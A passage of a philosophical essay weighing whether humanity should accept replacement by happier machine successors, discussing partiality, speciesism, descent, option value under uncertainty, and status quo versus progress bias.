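Whether the extra value is a fixed amount or a proportion matters as much as its size. Suppose again that human lives are worth 100 units in total. If humanity adds a fixed 20, successors have to be more than 20% better to outweigh it. But if both civilisations were a thousand times larger, human lives would be worth 100,000 units, and an advantage of just over 0.02% would outweigh the same 20 units. If humanity instead adds a fifth to the value of its future, successors need an advantage of more than 20% at any size. Frick's view seems closer to a fixed amount in this respect, because humanity's final value gives no reason to make the population larger. A big enough civilisation of slightly happier successors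 could therefore outweigh it, unless, as on a person-affecting view, their happiness is no reason to create them.

A person can at least work out how much weight she herself gives to humanity. She can imagine successors who would be as numerous as human beings, last as long and live as well as we do now, and ask how much worse off every later human generation would have to be before she preferred the successors. If she would accept a loss of up to 5% to keep humanity, then she values humanity at about 5% of the well-being in its future, and she should accept its replacement by successors who live 10% better.

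## Partiality toward human beings

A person who would give up 5% of humanity's future well-being to keep humanity may be partial to human beings rather than attached to the status quo. Partiality means giving extra weight to some beings because of one's relation to them, and it doesn't require any fondness for what already exists. A football supporter wants her club to win the cup whether or not it won last year, while someone who likes things as they are wants last year's winner to keep it. Likewise, a person strongly partial to humanity wants to keep it in our world, and in the swap case, where machines were here first, she wants human beings to replace them.

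The bias argument attributes the refusal to replace humanity to a tendency to favour what exists, so it does not apply to someone who refuses because she is partial to human beings. A critic might revise the argument and say that she would have sided with machines if she had been one. She probably would have, but this undermines only a belief that human beings are *better*. A father knows that he would have loved a different child just as much if that child had been his, and this gives him no reason to love his daughter less. The partial person can also agree that an impartial visitor should prefer humanity's successors.

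We can't use the swap case to distinguish someone who is partial to humanity for its history from someone attached to the status quo, because the human beings in it have no history. To tell the two apart, we could imagine an old machine civilisation on a distant planet that might peacefully make way for settlers from Earth. The settlers would bring our history, so the partial person would favour them, while someone who sides with whatever exists would favour the machines.

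### Speciesism

Critics of someone who is partial to human beings need a different charge, usually speciesism, which Larry Page levelled at Elon Musk. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the term. *Science and Speciesism* gives the principle behind the charge, that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) says the charge can be tempting when AI is smarter and more capable than we are, because standing in its way may look like parochial selfishness, but the paper urges people not to give up their responsibilities.

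The principle doesn't quite apply to the replacement offer, because successors who never come to exist have no interests to neglect. The critic therefore has to claim more broadly that it is wrong to prefer one future to another based on which species lives in it.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends partiality toward human beings against the charge of prejudice. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which human beings could matter, but they matter to us, which he finds unsurprising. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. Singer thinks we should consider properties such as self-awareness and rationality instead. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, we value being human too. If they count because a world that contains them is simply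 better, he suspects a leftover belief that the universe favors us.

Williams then imagines visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence is destructive, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In a harsher version, they conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Human beings would split into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would organise under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams takes this to show that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. We rarely spell it out, because no other animal can appeal to its own species in reply.

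A collaborator who relies only on principles he shares with the aliens might have to accept even humanity's removal. If he hesitated, he couldn't be sure he wasn't giving in to another prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's reply to Williams that he would be on the side that does what is right. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but if it were, he thinks we should set aside the instinct to defend our species. Grau sides with Williams but admires Singer's candour.

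Williams's aliens are a poor test of loyalty to humanity, however, because they impose their plans on us. Someone with no special feeling for the species could object that they have no right to remove people who haven't agreed. A test of loyalty alone would have the aliens only present their case and leave us to decide whether to have children. That version is close to the replacement offer, and a person who still sided with humanity would need a reason like Williams's, based on loyalty to the species.

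### The comparison with racism

A racist might also say "He's one of us", and Williams offers two replies. First, racists have seldom treated race as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "It's a human being" works as a reason without such claims. Second, animals can't ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced.

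Savulescu objects to the first reply that racists could also drop their rationalisations and treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be deep. Grau may be right about what Williams meant, but a racist who gave no reasons would be no better than one who gave bad ones. The second reply fails against the replacement offer, since the successors could presumably argue at least as well as we can. Williams himself says that intelligent visitors would raise a new kind of question.

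The objection is even more pressing when the example involves race. Suppose a man learns that in two centuries, through ordinary births and migration, most people in his country will have a different skin colour from his. He objects, even though he accepts that they will live better than people do now. His preference may deprive nobody of anything, but it is still racist. A defender of partiality has to explain why refusing nonhuman successors is different.

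In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) suggest that partiality to a group is justified only if belonging to it is valuable for its own sake. They think that merely belonging to a species isn't valuable in this way, but that sharing a history may be. Human beings share a history because they developed the capacities that make them persons, such as self-consciousness, together and with nobody else. If a fire threatens a permanently unconscious human being and a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, and we can save only one, they think we must save the extraterrestrial. If both are persons, they think we may save the human being.

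*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), by the same three authors, develops the idea by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Hurka holds that a shared history supports loyalty only if it produced something good, so a former SS soldier can't justify favouring his old comrades. Good qualities aren't enough either. A cloned replica of a man's wife would have all her qualities but no history with him.

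This gives a reasonable answer to the man who objects to his country's future. Skin colour is not a valuable relationship, and people of every colour can share his country's history. His position would be different if he cared about its language. Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity, and a Basque who hopes that people will still speak Basque in two centuries is not racist, especially if any newcomer can become Basque by learning it. Partiality towards humanity is easiest to defend in the same way, as loyalty to a shared life that outsiders could join. But this defence gives less reason to reject successors who have joined.

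Pugh and colleagues consider reasons of partiality toward human beings weak, because these reasons apply only after we have given every person, human or not, what we owe them. This limit matters less in the replacement case because, as their second paper points out, a being can't be harmed by not being brought into existence. They therefore think partiality could justify refusing to replace humanity with superior "post-humans", even if the replacement would be impartially better. They admit that other philosophers doubt whether partiality toward a whole species makes sense, and that it may turn out to be a form of speciesism.

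### Panickssery's argument from kinship

Nina Panickssery's preference for her own kind rests on kinship rather than a shared history. She thinks biology has hardwired it into her. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't have them killed or sterilised to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological human beings, and she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own.

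Her comparison gets much of its force from the killing and sterilising, which the replacement offer excludes. A closer comparison is a grandmother who learns that her grandchildren have happily chosen to remain childless, and that a kinder family will take over the farm. She may well be sad, and it would be odd to call her sadness a bias, but few people would think her grandchildren owed it to her to have children.

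Appealing to biology does little to justify partiality. In reply to Panickssery, one person wrote that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting those who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Most people still endorse family love when they think about it, and this counts in its favour more than its biological origin does.

Panickssery accepts gradual change only if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She contrasts our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would also consider a vastly accelerated simulation of human evolution if everyone in it lived a real life and mattered for their own sake. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could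 reflect on every step.

Since she allows the simulation, her distinction between gradual change and replacement can't depend on how long the change takes or on having biological bodies. It can't depend on endorsement either, because people also freely choose to make way under the replacement offer. The distinction must therefore rest mostly on descent. Descent is a principled basis for partiality because people care about their children, who will care about theirs, so concern can pass down a chain whose ends have little in common. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point by comparing humanity with a person who has forgotten her early childhood but remains the same person through overlapping memories.

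Adoption makes it harder to say which replacements Panickssery's conditions permit. Suppose a tenth of the children in the next generation are artificial, and human parents adopt and raise them. The share rises by another tenth in each generation, with the approval of everyone involved. By the tenth generation, every new child is artificial, yet every generation has had parents who loved it. If adopted children count as family, Panickssery's conditions permit this replacement. If they don't, she has to explain why genes matter so much when she would accept descendants who emerged from a computer.

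### When descendants would be miserable

Partiality can also recommend having descendants whose lives would be bad. Handfield, in *A good exit*, argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, since they come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He divides the well-being of each generation *i* into two parts:

*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of generations there will ever be, *pᵢ* stands for private goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ*(*n*) stands for shared goods, which it gains when later generations carry on its projects.

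Suppose a generation has 10 units of private goods and would gain 3 units of shared goods if another generation followed. The next generation would live in misery, with a well-being of −20. By having children, the first generation raises its own well-being from 10 to 13, but the total for both falls to −7. Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face a choice like this if it lasts long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will eventually become hostile to life. People would then have partial reasons to continue the species but an impartial duty to let it end. He warns that they may be reluctant to recognise this duty, and that doing so could take great moral courage.

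The duty arises when human lives would be wretched, not when successors would be better. It therefore gives no reason to accept the replacement offer, since human lives could stay good if the offer were refused. The duty does limit partiality. Wanting someone to finish one's work may be a reason to have descendants, but not however badly they would fare. Refusing the offer is easier to defend, because it makes nobody miserable and only forgoes happier lives.

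In a footnote, Handfield adds that the people who carry on our projects need not belong to our species, as long as there is cultural continuity between us. We would gain nothing if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce everything we had hoped to achieve. In the example, however, conscious machines that continued human culture and lived well could give the last generation its 3 units without creating any miserable people.

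### Could successors be our descendants?

Some people already think of AI as humanity's heir. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. One suggestion is that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA as a time capsule. Such a capsule would preserve something of us, but it would not be our descendant.

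Machines would originate with us, since we would build them and train them on what we have written. But origin alone would not make them our descendants, since people also build kettles. Descent also doesn't require much inherited material. A person gets, on average, only about a thousandth of her DNA from any one ancestor ten generations back, yet she is still that ancestor's descendant.

Shared values are not enough either, as Handfield's example of distant aliens shows. They may not even be necessary, because a son who rejects everything his parents believe is still their son. For whole cultures, though, Handfield suggests that a generation whose practices we found hateful might have little claim to be our cultural descendants.

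Upbringing is a more promising basis for partiality. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that people treat the most advanced AI systems as good parents treat children, supporting their autonomy so that they make human values their own. The paper's test of success is whether the systems deceive less and make better decisions in situations their training didn't cover. Passing would show that the systems had turned out well, but parents love a child before they know how the child will turn out. One person who replied to Panickssery would want to meet any successors first, and to feel the joy he feels when watching a young human play and learn. He thinks we might create beings who inspire more love than humans do.

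Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us had always been made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that we wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still count these neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which is older than genetics. If Grau is right, "one of us" can include beings with quite different bodies. But these neighbours have lived among us all along as our friends and relatives, and newly made machines would have no such past.

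The replacement offer specifies how well the successors would live but not how they would be related to us. Someone partial to human beings can therefore refuse it when the successors are strangers and reconsider when they have grown up in human families. She might still object to losing human children, since parents who adopt a child still want their other children. But if she came to see the successors as family, she could no longer discount their happiness on the grounds that they were someone else's descendants. She would have to compare the two futures as she would compare the prospects of her own possible grandchildren, giving full weight to the successors' better lives.

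## Uncertainty, irreversible change and bias toward the new

Even someone who thought of the successors as her own grandchildren would want to know whether they were really happy. In the replacement offer their happiness is certain, but no actual proposal could guarantee it. That uncertainty may give her a good reason to refuse that doesn't depend on partiality toward human beings or fondness for what already exists.

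The judge may doubt that the machines are conscious. If they aren't, a world full of them contains no happiness, even if they seem happy. She may also doubt that her own idea of a good life is complete. People could list pleasure, knowledge and friendship, build successors who have more of each, and leave out something nobody had put into words. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) suggests that some of what we value about human beings may be too subtle for explicit arguments, and warns that replacing humanity could destroy things we don't yet understand. Doubt about what is valuable applies even to the original offer, which promises only that the successors' lives are better by standards the judge accepts now.

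These doubts favor waiting because replacement would be so hard to undo. They wouldn't be enough on their own, since the successors might also turn out better than anyone expects. But if humanity waits, the successors can still take over if the doubts prove groundless, while after a mistaken replacement no human beings would remain to correct it. The successors might keep human DNA and be able to bring us back, but machines that felt nothing or had bad values would be the least likely to do it.

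### The value of waiting

Suppose that keeping humanity is worth 0. With probability *p*, the successors' world would be better by 50, and otherwise it would be worse by 100. Waiting costs 5 and reveals which is true, so that people can then replace humanity only if the successors' world would be better. The expected values are:

- replacing humanity now: 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 100
- waiting: 50*p* − 5

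| *p* | Keep humanity for good | Replace now | Wait and find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −92.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −10 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 48.5 | 44.5 |

Replacing now and waiting have equal value when 150*p* − 100 = 50*p* − 5, which gives *p* = 0.95. Waiting loses 5 but avoids a loss of 100 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is better than replacing now whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 5%. If the bad outcome were a loss of 1,000, perhaps because the machines felt nothing, waiting would be better whenever that chance was above 0.5%. When *p* is below 0.1, the successors are so unlikely to be better that finding out isn't worth losing 5, and people should keep humanity without waiting to find out.

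Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. An argument from option value does not depend on humanity having extra value because it already exists. If *p* were 1, replacing now would be worth 50 and waiting only 45, so option value would no longer be a reason to wait, but Cohen's reason for keeping humanity would be just as strong. The same calculation would also give a reason to delay replacing an established machine civilisation with untested human beings.

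The example assumes that waiting settles whether machines are conscious, but that question may stay open for a very long time. If waiting had only a one in ten chance of giving an answer, then at *p* = 0.6 it would be worth 0.1 × 30 − 5 = −2, and people would do better to keep humanity and stop investigating. Someone who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what evidence would satisfy her. If she gets that evidence and then asks to wait another generation, uncertainty is probably not her main reason.

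Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends status quo bias as a kind of natural caution. He argues that the reasons behind an established practice may become clear only after it is gone, when it is too late to prevent the harm, so people who resist a change without being able to say why aren't necessarily mistaken. He also argues that this resistance would not have evolved unless it had generally served us well. The point about hidden reasons is sound, and it is strongest for irreversible changes. The evolutionary point is weaker, because our ancestors' instincts developed in response to much smaller changes. Janhonen's caution also favours slow change over rapid change, so it might offer little resistance to a gradual transformation.

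### Unexpected gains

Bostrom and Ord respond to worries about risk by arguing that a change may also turn out better than anyone expects. On their view, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by probability. Humanity's successors might enjoy things we cannot imagine, just as *Australopithecus* could not imagine poetry.

Suppose the good outcome is worth 500 instead of 50. At *p* = 0.6, replacing humanity now is worth 260, so refusing for ever would be a serious mistake, but waiting is worth 295. The larger gain adds 270 to both values because people who wait can still have it later. For the same reason, the threshold of 0.95 doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

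Bostrom and Ord's reply is therefore a good answer to someone who would never accept replacement, but it doesn't show that people should accept it now. It would if the change were easy to reverse. Suppose people could undo a failed replacement at a total loss of 10. At *p* = 0.6, trying it immediately would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26, slightly more than waiting for the answer. Enhancing intelligence is closer to this case than replacing humanity, since a few volunteers could try a treatment while everyone else watched how they got on. People could also watch a small community of successors, but only if humanity still existed.

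The reply would also succeed if the gain might disappear during the wait. In the online discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one participant argues that people will probably find ways to destroy themselves with or without AI, and that powerful AI would be better at surviving. If so, waiting could leave Earth with neither humans nor successors. A risk that raised the loss from waiting from 5 to 45 would lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.55. This is a reason to build successors but not for humans to make way for them, because people could create the machines as insurance and go on having children.

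### Do people believe the stipulation?

People may also refuse the original offer because they doubt that the successors would live better, even though that is part of the offer. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) report seven studies with 968 participants. Even when the researchers explicitly told participants that an action in a moral dilemma would have a given result, participants substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

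Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found a large gap between what a story says will happen and what its readers believe will happen. In their second study, 401 people each read one of two stories. In one, a truck driver can hit a bystander to avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. Both stories said outright that killing the one person would save the five. Yet according to the study's statistical model, participants on average gave the five only about a 74% chance of surviving in the truck story and a 40% chance in the hostage story. The higher the chance they gave the five, the more likely they were to judge the killing morally better.

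Participants gave much the same estimates when asked before choosing, which is evidence against the idea that they lowered their estimates to justify a choice they had already made. The estimates were also similar when the story included another option that killed nobody. About nine in ten participants took that option, so they had no killing to justify. It is reasonable to distrust a gangster's promise, and people may likewise distrust a stranger's assurance that a machine is happy.

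A small doubt can justify refusing a modest improvement. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that replacing humanity with its successors would make the world 5 units better, but thinks that it would otherwise make the world 100 units worse. Her expected loss from replacement is 0.25 units, so she should refuse. If the improvement were 50 units instead, she would expect a gain of 42.5 units, and the same doubt would no longer justify keeping humanity permanently.

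Researchers could ask participants how likely it is that the successors are conscious and live better. If people who are completely convinced hardly ever refuse, doubt probably explains most refusals, although people who like machines may be more willing both to believe they are happy and to accept them. A better experiment would randomly assign participants to different stories. Half might read only that the machines are happy, while the others also read that machines have lived beside human beings for a thousand years and that every early doubt about their feelings has been settled. If the longer story makes people more confident that the machines are happy and more willing to accept replacement, doubt was at least part of their reason for refusing.

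Another approach is to increase the benefit and see who still refuses. In a survey experiment described in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, 5,556 Americans read about a technology whose benefits, risks and other features varied at random. About 53% would adopt it. Presenting it as an enhancement rather than a way to restore lost abilities reduced adoption by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026) reports that about 28% would not adopt it however large the benefit.

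This 28% did not necessarily have a principled objection. Someone who is only weighing risks might also refuse however large the promised benefit, because larger promises can be harder to believe. If he gives a promised gain of 10 units a 50% chance of coming true and a promised gain of 100 units a 5% chance, he expects 5 units from either, so the larger promise is no more persuasive. To distinguish principled objection from disbelief, researchers would need to measure what people believe as well as what they would accept.

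If someone finds that she refused the replacement offer only out of doubt, she has no objection to the offer as stated. But her refusal was not an example of status quo bias, because she was answering a different question from the one the philosopher meant to ask.

### Progress bias

When evidence is scarce, people can be too hopeful as well as too fearful. Hofmann uses "progress bias" for anything that produces unwarranted optimism about science and technology. He argues that philosophers have exaggerated how much status quo bias holds new technology back. He thinks the bias is at best one of many influences on people's attitudes and may not be a particularly important cause of irrational decisions.

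Hofmann (2023), in *Biases in bioethics*, describes progress bias more narrowly as a tendency to argue for something because it symbolises novelty and progress. He relates it to "adoption addiction", in which people are keener to invest in shiny new technologies than to get rid of old, inefficient ones. He also lists a tendency to think that more is better than less, which he sees in the claim that more intelligence is better than normal intelligence, and a tendency to prefer advanced systems to simple ones. An accelerationist who wants the universe to contain more intelligence and complexity might have all of these biases or might have good reasons, and Hofmann's list doesn't help to tell which.

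There is less evidence for a general bias toward the new than for status quo bias, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Wu's attempt to confirm that people think better of older technologies was inconclusive, but Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology* describes studies that found this pattern across more than 60 technologies. Both biases may also occur in the same group. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* reports a survey of leaders in medical librarianship, in which status quo bias was one of the two biases they most often noticed in their colleagues and novelty bias came third. The survey recorded the leaders' impressions and did not measure their colleagues' biases directly.

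Historical examples are an unreliable guide to whether status quo bias or bias toward the new does more harm. Caviola and colleagues note that some countries once banned coffee, which suggests that people reject new things too readily. But coffee is a convenient example because it turned out well. People also opposed adding lead to petrol when that was new, and they were right because the lead was poisonous.

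Accusing successionists of progress bias should require the same kind of evidence as accusing their opponents of status quo bias. An experimenter could describe identical successors to two groups of participants, telling one group that the successors are a new invention and the other that they are a revived species that flourished on Earth long before humans. If participants were more willing to make way for the invention, novelty would be a likely explanation. The result would be especially striking because a species that was here first might seem to have a better claim to the planet.

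### Why successionism might spread

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has a more specific explanation of why some people come to favour replacing humanity. He treats this view, successionism, as a collection of memes, ideas that people pass on to one another, and argues that it might spread, whether or not it is true, because it relieves a painful conflict. Many people who develop AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they are speeding it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that AI could make human achievements obsolete, and frightened of a future without any value. They want to be on the winning side, and centuries of experience have taught people that technology usually makes life better.

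A developer who decides that AI *should* replace humanity can escape all these tensions at once. She can believe that her work is heroic, that history is on her side, and that the future will be good. She doesn't have to invent this view, known as successionism, because its parts are already familiar. People have long described humans as mere apes, and the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Kulveit considers successionism one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. Other developers tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI first.

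Kulveit says he is not examining whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. In the discussion of his post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about belief in AI risk. Other participants suggest that belief in a looming catastrophe might appeal to people who like to feel they have a secret and important insight. They also suggest that thinking disaster is almost certain might even be comforting, since further bad news then hurts less and nobody's failure to prevent it makes much difference.

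Kulveit replies that he doubts arguments are the main reason successionism spreads. He says ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. That may be a fair comment on slogans about the arc of history, but it doesn't answer Shiller, a philosopher who argues from what we owe to future generations.

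Explaining what causes a belief doesn't refute it. The well-documented tendency to favour existing things therefore doesn't establish that humanity should be replaced, nor does a suspected need for comfort among successionists establish that it shouldn't be. Kulveit's explanation, the need for comfort, also has less evidence behind it. People plausibly adopt comforting beliefs, but he offers no data showing that successionists were troubled by AI risk before they changed their minds. One participant in the discussion thinks most of them never felt any fear or sadness about AI.

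His account predicts that the pressure will be strongest among people close to AI development and will grow as more powerful systems approach, which researchers could test. Finding more successionists inside AI companies than outside would support the account only weakly, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more likely to work there, and people who are worried may leave. A better test would be to ask new employees how much AI risk troubles them and then follow them for several years. If the most troubled were also the most likely to become successionists, that would be stronger evidence for the account.

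Until then, his advice is more useful than his diagnosis. He recommends that people pause whenever an elegant solution to their worries about AI also makes them heroes. People who see themselves as humanity's last defenders could follow it too.

In an actual decision, both biases would probably do much of their harm by distorting estimates of *p*, the probability that the successors' world would be better. A person attached to the present might put *p* at 0.2 and an AI enthusiast at 0.9. In the worked example, both should still wait, because waiting is best for any value between 0.1 and 0.95. Bias would change the decision only if it pushed an estimate past one of those limits, for example by raising the enthusiast's estimate from 0.9 to 0.97.
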